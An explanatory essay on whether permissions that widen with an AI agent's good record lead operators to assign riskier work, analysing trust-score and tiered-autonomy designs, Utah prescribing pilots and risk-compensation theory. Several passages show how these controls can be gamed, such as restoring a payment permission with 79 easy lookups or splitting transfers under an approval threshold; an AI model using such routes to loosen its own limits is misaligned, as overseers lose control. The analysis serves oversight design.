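# Do dynamic safety limits lead operators to give AI agents more risk?

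## What is a dynamic safety limit, and what would offsetting it mean?

A dynamic safety limit is a restriction on an AI system that loosens when the system's record is good and tightens when the record worsens. Companies have begun to put such limits on AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might only be able to look up orders in its first weeks. After a month with few errors, the software around it lets it issue refunds on its own, and if errors rise again, the software removes that permission.

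In the post *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes its own four-tier design. Every new agent starts on probation, where it can only read and list records. In the second tier it can also write, and a person approves high-risk actions. In the third it can execute and modify while the system flags anomalies for review. In the fourth it has full access, and people audit its work only afterwards. An agent moves up after a sustained good score and moves down immediately after a serious safety failure. A rule on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) is closer to the clean month. It requires errors on under 0.5% of operations that write data, and human overrides on under 3%, over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer.

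The worry is that these limits may lead people to give an agent riskier work. A manager who sees that the refund agent has reached the top tier may give it tasks that nobody would have given it at the bottom tier, such as larger refunds or account closures. Taking more risk in response to a safety measure is called risk compensation, an idea best known from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. If operators of AI agents behave this way, the added risk offsets part of the safety gain, and possibly all of it.

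### Operators, permissions and exposure

The shop in the example is the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and chooses its tasks and permissions. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product and sets its defaults. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave. It uses "operators" in nearly the same sense, for those who build on Anthropic's platform, as distinct from the users of the finished product. One company can be both developer and operator. A programmer who switches off the approval prompts on a coding agent is also acting as its operator.

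A permission is an action or resource that the agent may use without asking a person first. A guardrail is a technical check that blocks, limits or flags what the agent does, such as a filter that stops any command containing a password. The two interact because a dynamic limit responds to a record that often includes the guardrail's log of blocked actions. Here, "monitored stability" means the measured rate of errors, blocked actions or anomalies used to adjust the limit.

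Many limits in use are static. A case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos sorted requests to its IT support agent by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, on its own, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these as safeguards improve, but people will decide whether and when to change the limits, which do not adjust automatically after a good month.

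A limit can also change with things other than the agent's record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that oversight should vary with the task, so that an agent doing something irreversible gets less freedom than the same agent drafting an email. The question of risk compensation arises most directly with limits that widen on a good record, because they reward the operator for a month without incidents and task-based limits do not.

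Exposure is how much can go wrong. It depends on the number of actions, their reach and the size of the possible loss. A rough model of expected harm is

expected harm = N × p × L

where N is the number of actions, p the chance that an action goes wrong and L the average loss when one does. Guardrails mostly work on p. The operator sets N and has a great deal of say over L, by deciding whether the agent handles $20 refunds or $2,000 ones, and whether it works on a copy of the customer database or the live one. The operator's choices can push p up as well. IMDA lists task complexity among the factors that make errors more likely, so an error rate earned on simple refunds may be a poor guide to disputed ones.

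### Widening, added exposure and complacency

When harm rises after an agent's promotion, there are at least three possible reasons, and they are easy to confuse.

One case is intended widening, in which the designers meant the agent to do more once its record justified it. AWS presents this as the purpose of the scheme, since an agent limited to reading leaves most of its value unused. If unsupervised refunds lead to slightly more mistakes than supervised ones, that isn't offsetting, because the designers accepted those mistakes when they wrote the rule.

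With added exposure, by contrast, the operator does something that the rule neither required nor allowed for, because the agent now seems safe. For example, the manager doubles the number of refunds that go through the agent, or connects it to the queue for account closures. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this idea to AI by analogy with seatbelts in cars, citing the sociologist Bruno Latour for the point that operators may use up a safety improvement by behaving more riskily. The analogy gives a reason to look for the effect in AI but doesn't show that it occurs there.

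Nobody can separate intended widening from added exposure afterwards unless the designers wrote down the workload they expected. A rule that grants "full access" to a top-tier agent doesn't specify whether the agent should then process a thousand refunds a month or fifty thousand. The tier table in the AWS design lists permissions but gives no figures for volume or value.

Complacency is paying less attention to a system that has worked well, without deciding to take more risk. The refund agent does the same work as before, but the employee who samples its log no longer reads it closely. In the January edition of the Singapore framework, IMDA describes automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, as a particular danger when the system has been reliable. A dynamic limit also grants its widest permissions when the system has been reliable.

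Telling complacency from a choice to accept more risk is hard. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent varies with how risky the task feels, how far they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. Fatigue fits complacency, because a tired reviewer who approves a refund with little scrutiny has not made a decision about risk. Trust could fit either explanation. A team that trusts its agent may gradually check less without deciding to, or it may agree to check only one refund in fifty. Only the agreement would be risk compensation, but the log would show the same fall in checking in both cases.

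Complacency can also loosen the limit. The tianpan.co rule and the AWS design both count human rejections or overrides against the agent. A reviewer who has stopped checking the agent's work rejects very little, so the agent's record improves and its permissions may widen even though its work is no better.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to an agent's record. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. This finding does not establish whether a run of clean results makes people more generous than the record warrants.

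### The offset fraction

The size of the effect can be put as a single number. The offset fraction is the share of the expected safety gain that changed behaviour cancels:

offset fraction = (actual harm − harm expected if behaviour had not changed) ÷ (earlier harm − harm expected if behaviour had not changed)

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 refunds a month and makes harmful errors on 10 of them. A new guardrail halves the error rate, so with the same workload the shop should see 5 harmful errors a month. Pleased with the results, the shop sends the agent 1,400 refunds a month, and 7 go wrong. Harmful errors have fallen by 3 instead of the expected 5, so the offset fraction is (7 − 5) ÷ (10 − 5), or 40%.

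| Harmful events a month, after the guardrail | Offset fraction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −20% | People became more careful |
| 5 | 0% | No offset |
| 7 | 40% | Partial offset |
| 10 | 100% | Full offset: harm is back where it started |
| 12 | 140% | More than full offset: harm is higher than before |

The more harm a guardrail prevents per task, the more extra use it takes to cancel its benefit. If a guardrail removes a share r of the harm per task, and the operator responds only by raising the number of similar tasks by a share g, the offset fraction is g(1 − r) ÷ r. Use must double to cancel the benefit of a guardrail that halves harm per task, grow tenfold for one that removes 90%, and grow by 25% for one that removes 20%. Strong protection is therefore hard to offset by volume alone, but operators can also offset it in other ways, most obviously by increasing the size of the possible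 loss.

So the choice of what to count matters. Suppose the 10 original errors cost $100 each, but the shop also moved the agent to larger refunds, so the 7 later errors cost $200 each. The offset is still 40% when measured in events. When measured in money, harm should have fallen from $1,000 to $500 but rose to $1,400, an offset of 180%. An operator who looked only at the error count would report a success even though the errors cost $400 more in total.

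For a dynamic limit, the expected figure should include any intended widening, because that is part of the measure and not a reaction to it. If the designers foresaw that lighter supervision would add one harmful event a month, expected harm in the first example is 6 and the offset is (7 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6), or 25%. The offset therefore depends on what the designers planned for as well as on the 7 events that occurred. Complacency is a change in behaviour, so the offset includes it, and a measured offset of 40% does not by itself mean that anyone chose to run more risk. The fraction is also useless when a guardrail was expected to reduce harm only slightly, because the denominator is then close to zero and small chance variations produce very large percentages.

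### When an offset is worth having

An offset can be acceptable, because the extra use that causes it usually has value. Askell and colleagues write that being unhelpful is never "trivially 'safe'" and treat excessive caution as a real downside. Anthropic has an interest in that view because it sells the use of its models, but the view can still be right. Suppose each refund the agent handles saves the shop $3 of staff time. With an error rate of 0.5% and a loss of $100 per error, the expected loss is 50 cents a refund. At 2,400 refunds a month, the agent would cause 12 harmful events, an offset of 140%, but the extra 1,400 refunds would still save the shop a net $3,500 or so.

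Some of the added harm may also replace harm that employees were already causing. Before the shop gave the agent 400 more refunds, employees presumably handled them. If they got 1% wrong, the transfer removed 4 of their errors and added 2 by the agent. Counting only the agent's errors would give an offset of 40%, even though the transfer left customers as a whole better off.

The case changes when the losses fall on someone else. If the same agent handles account closures, where an error costs $1,000, the expected loss rises to $5 a task against a saving of $3. An operator who bore the whole loss would stop using the agent for this. But if customers bear $4 of the $5, in lost data and time spent on complaints, the operator gains $2 on each task, even though the operator and customers together lose $2. IMDA gives the example of an agent that leaks data to outside services or disrupts them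 with too many requests, where the people affected may have no relationship with the operator. So the same offset fraction can result from a sensible use of a better tool or from a transfer of risk to people who never agreed to it.

### What would settle the question

The question is whether operators respond to permissions earned through a good record by adding exposure the designers did not plan for, and how much of the safety gain this cancels.

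Existing tests of dynamic limits cannot measure offsetting because they hold the operator's behaviour fixed. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) compared a dynamic policy with a static one and three other alternatives on the same 100 simulated histories of an agent's trust, stability and risk. It generated the histories independently of the policy, which makes the comparison fair but fixes the offset at zero, because no simulated manager could respond to a promotion by assigning harder work. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), whose system includes a trust score that rises slowly and falls sharply, likewise ran agents with and without its protection on identical tasks. Such experiments help to estimate harm if behaviour had not changed, which is one of the three quantities in the formula.

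To test for offsetting, a study would need to record the work that real operators gave an agent before and after its permissions widened, including the number of tasks, their reach, the money or data at stake, and how carefully people checked the results. It would also need a comparison group whose agents had equally good records but whose limits did not change, because companies are giving agents more work every month for reasons unrelated to safety. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from studies of drivers, patients, investors and pilots, and its relevance depends on how closely the protection in each study resembles a limit that changes with an agent's own record.

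## How does a system decide when an agent has earned wider permissions?

Any rule that adjusts an agent's permissions must specify what to measure, who or what changes the limit, and how fast the limit loosens or tightens. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes an early version of adjustable limits. Machine learning systems often act too quickly for a person to approve each decision, and slowing them to human speed removes much of the reason for using them. Manheim looked for a safeguard between two existing kinds, provable limits and circuit breakers. A provable limit, such as a rule that keeps a self-driving car far enough behind the next car to stop in time, works only where engineers fully understand how the system behaves. A circuit breaker, such as a cap on price moves in a financial market, doesn't require that understanding but guarantees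 much less.

Under a "dynamic safety envelope", a system keeps acting within limits that people adjust at their own pace, while automated monitoring looks for unusual conditions. Manheim's example is software that bans propaganda accounts. If the pattern of bot behaviour suddenly changes, the software could stop and wait for a review, in case an attacker is manipulating the data it learns from. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018. The proposal also allowed a regulator or industry body to control the limits instead of the operator. Apart from a state pilot in Utah, the designs below leave that control with the operator.

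### AGENTCAP's trust score

In AGENTCAP, the authorization system built by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, software updates the limit after every action. Each agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. With the default settings, a normal outcome changes the score to

t' = t + 0.01(1 − t)

and an anomaly changes it to

t' = 0.7t

An anomaly is either a request that AGENTCAP denies or a completed action that the surrounding software labels as anomalous. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to a perfect score, while an anomaly cuts the score by 30%.

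One anomaly lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.56, which is 0.44 below 1. Each normal outcome then shrinks that gap by 1%, so after n of them the score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ. The score returns to 0.8 after 79 normal outcomes, when 0.99ⁿ has fallen below 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.45. A second anomaly in a row would have lowered the score to 0.392, and a third to 0.274. By default, the agent loses permission to write data after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third, when the software puts it in a sandbox.

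Individual permissions can have their own thresholds. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A new agent meets this threshold and can make payments immediately, but one anomaly suspends the permission. A long clean record doesn't prevent the suspension, because one anomaly lowers even a perfect score of 1 to 0.7. It does slightly delay sandboxing, which happens after four anomalies in a row instead of three if the agent's score starts close to 1.

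The published rules could also turn one anomaly into several. Suppose an agent with a score of 0.56 asks to make a legitimate payment. The score is below the threshold, so AGENTCAP denies the request and counts the denial as another anomaly. A second attempt lowers the score to 0.274 and puts the agent in the sandbox. The agent can't get out by raising its score, because AGENTCAP denies every request from a sandboxed agent and each denial lowers the score again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings and found that agents were sandboxed after 1 to 10 anomalies. The legitimate request in each trial still went through, but the trials did not cover an operator trying to get blocked work done.

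Recovery depends on the number of actions, not time. An agent that acts every ten seconds completes 79 actions in about 13 minutes. The formula also gives every normal outcome the same weight, so 79 balance lookups restore the permission to send money. An operator who wanted to restore payments quickly could give the agent lookups to do.

### RiskGate's Viability Index

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe RiskGate, a system whose automatic controller can tighten limits but never loosen them. It summarises the agent's condition in a Viability Index between −1 and 1:

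VI = 0.5 × safety margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin

The safety margin is based on how far the agent's recent pattern of transactions and tool use has drifted from its usual pattern. The fairness margin is based on the gap between how often the system blocks one group of customers and how often it blocks everyone else. The stability margin is based on whether RiskGate's threshold-setting has become erratic. Each margin is the share of the allowed range that is left, or (limit − measured value) ÷ limit. For example, if the limit on the gap between customer groups is 25 percentage points and the measured gap is 2.6 points, the fairness margin is about 0.9.

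The controller tightens its thresholds when the index falls below 0.3, when a straight line through the last 50 readings suggests the index will soon reach zero, or when any margin runs out. If it cannot tighten them further, it stops the agent. Only a person or a slower learning process that tries different thresholds and scores the results can loosen them.

Marín and Chaudhary give two reasons for this asymmetry. First, an attacker who could trigger automatic loosening could give the agent more freedom while the readings still looked healthy. Second, a person can reverse an unnecessary block, but usually can't reverse a fraud that has gone through. However, the controller can't loosen an overly tight limit by itself, so the limit may stay too tight until somebody notices.

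The learning process is less cautious than the controller. It scores a wrongly blocked action at −2 and a missed anomaly at −1, which creates an incentive for looser thresholds, though Marín and Chaudhary call this scoring conservative.

A high index can also miss a serious problem. In one worked example, an agent sends five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just under the $5,000 threshold for a second person's approval. The index starts at 0.913 and barely moves, but a separate rule that looks at the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer. In another example, the gap between customer groups exceeds its limit while the index is still 0.634, because the other two margins are healthy and raise the average. RiskGate checks each margin separately for this reason. Both examples are calculations from assumed values, and Marín and Chaudhary leave measured tests to later work. Still,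 they show why an operator shouldn't treat a reading of 0.9 as a reason to allow larger transfers.

### Permissions that depend on evidence

An agent's record can be accurate but have little bearing on present conditions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a design to address this problem. The person or organisation in charge sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below that ceiling, software determines the current permissions from evidence such as test results and monitoring data. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to the agent's current conditions, and a policy states which permissions the remaining evidence supports.

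Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests under certain assumptions about how volatile and liquid the market would be. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the test results are still valid for the conditions tested but no longer apply to the current market. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each order, or let the agent only make recommendations, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. A new model, prompt or set of stored memories can have the same effect, because the earlier evidence may no longer describe the current system.

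How quickly an agent's permissions change depends on the evidence. They shrink once the system registers that some of the evidence no longer applies, and they recover or expand when new evidence supports them. A month without incidents does not widen them unless the policy treats it as relevant evidence. Narrowing also affects queued orders, because the software rejects an old approval if the agent's limits change before the order is sent. Shajari tested contraction, recovery and this rejection of old approvals in a prototype with a simulated broker. The tests show only that the rules run as intended in that setting. Shajari also discusses a similar scheme, Earned Authority, in which permissions can shrink freely under a fixed ceiling but need specified evidence to expand.

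A simpler way to connect trust to the work at hand is to compare the two for each action. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, propose a safety margin ratio:

safety margin ratio = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action

The system runs the action without human approval above an upper threshold, asks for confirmation between the upper and lower thresholds, and blocks the action below the lower one. At the same level of trust, a $20 refund might go through while a $2,000 refund waits for approval. This would stop an operator from moving to larger refunds unnoticed, if the risk figure reflects the size of the refund.

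### A separate level for each skill

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, attach trust to single skills instead of to the whole agent. Each skill has one of four levels:

- At "shadow", the agent drafts an action but never carries it out.
- At "assist", a person approves each draft first.
- At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample.
- At "full", the agent acts freely and people audit the results later.

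A sales agent could decide on its own whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, but only draft contract terms. Some actions, such as legal commitments and refunds above a set amount, need approval however well the agent has done on other tasks.

Only a person can raise a level, though software may lower one after a severe drop in performance. Agents cannot edit the setting. Larsen and Moghaddam do not specify how results should otherwise affect the level, so the design has no equivalent of AGENTCAP's 79 outcomes, and how quickly permissions widen depends on the manager's judgement.

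That manager may be under pressure to move quickly. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend that companies adopting the design measure success mainly by time to full autonomy, checked against how often performance drops and how often the company has to reverse a change. The main measure gives teams a reason to promote an agent early. This is a position paper and nobody has tested the design, so the strength of that pressure is unknown.

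### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported three stages of physician review. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, physicians check the AI's recommendations for the first 100 patients before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, then check afterwards for roughly the next 500 patients, after which the review becomes lighter. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) instead describes the second stage as covering the first 500 prescriptions, after which doctors review a sample.

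The type of work stays the same as the review loosens. The AI handles mild to moderate acne with treatments applied to the skin, and a human doctor takes the harder cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars Nolla from using its exemption for services outside the approved proposal. All parties must agree in writing to any change to the proposal, so Nolla can't add a new kind of treatment on its own, even if the first 100 patients do well. Nolla must also send the state monthly reports that include the number of patients, one of the figures needed to detect added exposure.

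Nolla would like wider permissions. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the programme might one day accept patients from age 13 if the data are good enough, and that similar systems could treat urinary tract infections and influenza. If the state agreed, the widening would be intended and would not count as added exposure.

An earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes to treatment plans. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class alone. After that, the programme samples about 10% for review. An AI with a good record on blood pressure drugs would therefore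 still need a physician to verify its first 250 renewals in another class.

In Utah's Doctronic pilot, the AI must show consistent safety before each looser phase, not just handle enough cases, according to a letter from state officials cited in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. When the AI and the physician disagree, reviewers assess how serious the difference is. At the time of the letter, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the staged approach in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) because human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

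### Which designs go beyond the starting point?

Some of these designs can give an agent more permissions than it started with, while others mostly remove permissions and restore them.

| Design | What narrows the limit | What widens it | Can it go beyond the starting point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTCAP | Software, after each anomaly | Software, slowly, after each normal outcome | Not for payments in the sample policy, which a new agent can already make |
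| RiskGate | An automatic controller, when a warning level is reached | A person, or a slow learning process | Never through the controller |
| Assurance-conditioned authorization | Evidence that stops applying | New evidence that does apply | Yes, up to the declared ceiling |
| Trust gradient | A person, or software after a severe drop in performance | A person only | Yes, from drafting to full autonomy |
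| Nolla pilot | The state and Nolla, by changing the agreement | Patient numbers, within the agreed plan | Yes for acting without prior review, no for new kinds of treatment |

In AGENTCAP, when an agent earns wider permissions depends on the policy. If an operator set a threshold of 0.9 for large payments, a new agent would need 69 normal outcomes in a row before it could make them. The same formula can therefore grant new permissions as well as restore old ones.

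If a system restores an agent's payment permission after an anomaly, the shop can resume the work it was already doing. But when an agent moves from drafting contracts to signing them, the operator has new work to assign it and no record of how it performs when its mistakes take effect.

### What a clean record can prove

The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of how much a run without failures can show. Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its actions, independently each time. The chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

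(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

AGENTCAP restores an agent's payment permission after 79 clean outcomes. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 ÷ 79, or about 3.8%, so the agent could still fail on nearly one action in 25. An agent that fails 2% of the time has about a one in five chance of completing 79 actions without a failure.

| Failures in the record | Actions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
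|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 3.8% |
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 500 | 1.3% |

Even the longer records in this table may be too short to support the limits that rely on them. The tianpan.co rule requires at least 500 operations and sets a 0.5% limit on the error rate. An agent with no errors in 500 operations could have a true error rate of 0.6%. An agent with two errors would pass with a measured rate of 0.4%, although its true rate could be as high as 1.3%.

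Operators need far more evidence to show that serious failures are rare. To show with the same confidence that an agent causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 actions, an operator would need about 30,000 actions without one. At 1,000 refunds a month, that would take two and a half years, and most companies would have changed the model by then.

The bound also covers only detected failures. If the checks catch half of all failures, 79 outcomes with no detected failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7.6%.

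### Records earned on easy tasks

The rule of three assumes that future tasks are like past ones, and wider permissions often break that assumption. Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example fails on 0.1% of simple refunds and 5% of disputed ones. In its first 500 refunds, 490 are simple and 10 are disputed. On average it would fail about once in those 500, a rate of 0.2%, and it has roughly a 90% chance of staying under a 0.5% limit.

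The manager then sends the agent an equal mix of simple and disputed refunds. The expected failure rate rises to 2.55%, almost 13 times as high. At 1,000 refunds a month, failures rise from about 2 to about 26. The agent is as good as it was before, but its earlier record contained very little information about disputed refunds, since even ten successes out of ten would leave an upper bound of 26% on their failure rate.

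Some designs have this gap built in. In the AWS scheme, a new agent earns permission to write based on a record that contains no writing. AGENTCAP keeps one score for the whole agent, so balance lookups can restore its permission to send money. In both cases, an operator can also improve the record, intentionally or not, by giving the agent easier work.

Scoring each skill or drug class separately narrows the gap, but tasks within a category can still differ. A skill called "refunds" might include a $20 return and a $2,000 dispute. By Shajari's distinction, a record of small returns would be valid evidence that doesn't apply to large disputes. Someone still has to decide in advance which differences between tasks matter.

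Larsen and Moghaddam's shadow level is another way to gather evidence. An agent can draft decisions on disputed refunds while employees make the real ones, and the company can compare the two before it changes any permissions. This tests the agent on harder work without letting its mistakes reach customers. It can't test how customers would react to the agent's decisions, or how carefully employees would check them once the agent was acting by itself.

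Fadul told KSL that Nolla had also tested more than 10,000 cases before its launch. If none of them had gone wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but only for patients who resemble the ones in the tests. The rate might be higher for patients who send poor photographs or leave out part of their medical history. The first 100 live patients are a much smaller sample, but they are the people the system will treat.

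## Why would an operator spend a safety margin?

Road safety research offers two theories of why people take more risk when something becomes safer. Sam Peltzman argued that people give up some safety to get more of other things they want. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people accept a certain level of risk and behave less carefully when a new protection lowers their risk below that level.

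### Safety as one good among several

*Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, summarises Peltzman's idea that people whose cars are safer than expected trade some of that safety for "driving intensity", such as higher speed. Suppose a driver can save ten minutes by speeding. A seatbelt lowers the expected injury from speeding, while the ten minutes are worth as much as before. The driver now gives up less safety to save the same time, and people tend to do more of something when they give up less to get it.

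This reasoning doesn't determine how much of the new safety drivers will use up. It could be a tenth or all of it. Peltzman's conclusion that they used up nearly all of it came from accident data, which later researchers disputed.

Operators of AI agents could reason in the same way. A manager may leave large refunds to employees because the agent would save $10 of staff time on each refund but cause an expected loss of $12. If a guardrail cuts the expected loss to $6, the agent becomes the cheaper option. A manager who then switches to the agent isn't being reckless, and may not even think of the switch as a decision about safety.

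The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans doubted that drivers make such calculations. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) pointed out that people will wait for a lift that is slower than the stairs, so they are unlikely to risk death to save a few seconds when driving. He also argued that drunk drivers don't speed to get home three minutes earlier. But he made an exception for employers who pay drivers by the hour, because they can easily put a price on time. A company that runs AI agents is in a similar position, so Peltzman's theory may fit operators better than it fits drivers. However, operators will find the expected loss harder to estimate, because serious failures are too rare to show up in a short record.

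### A target level of risk

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) proposed that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its "target level of risk." Homeostasis is the process by which a system keeps something steady, as the body does with its temperature.

*Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares the way drivers regulate risk to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust how they drive. Together, these adjustments produce the year's accidents. After a delay, people notice the accident rate, which changes the risk they perceive, and the cycle repeats. Better brakes disturb this process for a while, as an open window disturbs the temperature of a heated house, but the long-run average accident rate returns to its earlier level unless drivers become willing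 to accept a different level of risk.

The article also imagines a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette. If concern for their health were the only thing limiting how much smokers smoked, they would smoke twice as many. Fewer people would quit and more would start, so deaths from smoking would rise. People would then cut down on other unhealthy habits until their overall risk returned to its previous level.

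In this theory, the accident rate stays constant per hour on the road or per person. The rate per mile can still fall, because people in safer cars may drive further or faster. Similarly, the refund agent's error rate per refund could fall while the number of errors a month stays the same.

*Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, covers one of Wilde's favourite examples, the countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell at first because drivers were more cautious, then rose again once drivers found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This fits Wilde's thermostat model, but it would also fit Peltzman's theory, since in both people respond to the danger they perceive.

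### The dispute over Wilde's theory

Evans described behavioural responses with a number, f:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × change expected if behaviour stayed the same

Here f is the offset fraction with the sign reversed, so f = −0.4 means an offset of 40%. Risk homeostasis requires f = −1 in every case. Evans classified 24 comparisons of actual and expected changes. The results ranged from extra caution to more than full offset, and most values of f differed from −1.

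Evans also argued that the risks people accept vary widely. Deaths per mile were more than nine times as high on one class of rural road as on urban interstate highways, and more than ten times as high in the United States in 1921 as in 1988. Evans thought no reasonable conversion from deaths per mile to deaths per hour could remove differences this large. Drivers also face much more danger at junctions than between them, and can do little to reduce the difference.

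Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams accused Wilde of using evidence selectively. He had cited an article suggesting that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively, but not the many studies that found fewer driver deaths in such cars. O'Neill and Williams concluded that the theory had almost no empirical support.

*Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data* (Wilde, 1986) had already answered an earlier paper in which Evans gave seven cases against the theory. Wilde argued that all seven had explanations that fitted the theory, and that Evans had misunderstood target risk. In Wilde's view, one case was consistent with the theory, another contained an error, and others ignored economic changes or how much people drove. Wilde accepted that rebutting Evans did not prove the theory right, and called for controlled field experiments because people could argue about old accident statistics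 forever.

The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the target level of risk directly. If accidents stay level after a safety measure, supporters can say that people kept to their target, and if accidents fall, that the target fell too, perhaps because of a recession. A lower target could explain even the drop in US road deaths per head, which fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012. Evans complained that supporters had revised the theory each time data contradicted it, until no experiment could refute it.

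The theory has a partial defence. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. stress that the target level of risk depends on utility, meaning how much people value the results of risky and careful behaviour. They write that the theory would fail if utility had no influence on how people respond to a change in risk. So a researcher could test it by stating in advance how a safety measure would change the value of these results, and which way the target should move.

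But this defence brings Wilde's theory very close to Peltzman's. If people set their target by weighing costs and benefits, a guardrail that makes each task safer changes the costs, so it should usually change the target too. Full compensation is then only one possible result. The claim that people always restore the old level of risk is either false or untestable, depending on how Wilde's supporters define the target. The more modest claim that people respond to perceived risk, often after a delay, is much easier to defend. If that claim is right, a study that covers only the first month after a promotion might miss most of the change in operators' behaviour.

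### Trammell's model of an AI developer

The economist Philip Trammell has modelled when compensation should be partial, full or more than full. An AI developer benefits from safety work that other people do. S is the amount of this work, and the developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. Deployment either causes a catastrophe, which counts as zero, or goes well, which is worth C + k to the developer. The constant k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. In a simple version, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so the developer maximises

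expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C by a small unit increases the value of success by a fraction 1 ÷ (C + k) and reduces the chance of success by a fraction 1 ÷ S. The best choice of C makes these fractions equal, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the best choice is zero.

The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from 20 to 40. The units are arbitrary and the percentages are not forecasts.

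| Value of k | Developer's choice of C | Chance of catastrophe before | Expected chance if C had not changed | Actual chance after | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 30, then 50 | 78% | 53% | 71% | 75% |
| 0 | 20, then 40 | 63% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 10, then 30 | 39% | 22% | 53% | 178% |
| 10, with C capped at 10 | 10, then 10 | 39% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

The developer with the most to lose compensates the most because it is the most cautious when safety is poor. When k is 10, life without AI is well worth keeping, so the developer deploys nothing while S is 10 or less, and the risk is zero. Safety work removes its reason for holding back, so it starts to deploy and takes on risk. A developer with a negative k thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, so it was already taking large risks and has less caution to give up.

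If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common enough that more people died. Later improvements reduced the danger because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The cap in the table has a similar effect. Once a developer has all the capability it could want or is allowed to use, further safety work lowers the risk without being offset by added capability.

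Trammell therefore expects more than full compensation when the developer would rather go without AI than have a catastrophe, and safety fears are keeping it far below the capability it would otherwise choose. Trammell thinks partial compensation is more common, because these conditions often don't hold and people take time to respond. The model covers a single developer, so it leaves out competition between AI companies.

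It also leaves out a separate response, which economists call crowding out. If others do more safety work, the developer may do less. An operator could stop testing an agent because the company that built it has added a guardrail, even if the agent's workload stays the same.

### A worked model for an operator

The same logic applies to smaller losses. Suppose an operator sends an agent x thousand tasks a month. The first task saves $10, and each further thousand tasks lowers the saving on the next task by $1, because the operator hands over the most suitable work first. Each task has an expected loss of q dollars. The operator chooses x to maximise

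net benefit = bx − x²/2 − qx

where b = 10 and the result is in thousands of dollars. The operator stops when the next task saves only as much as it is expected to lose, so b − x = q. This gives x = b − q, and expected harm is q(b − q).

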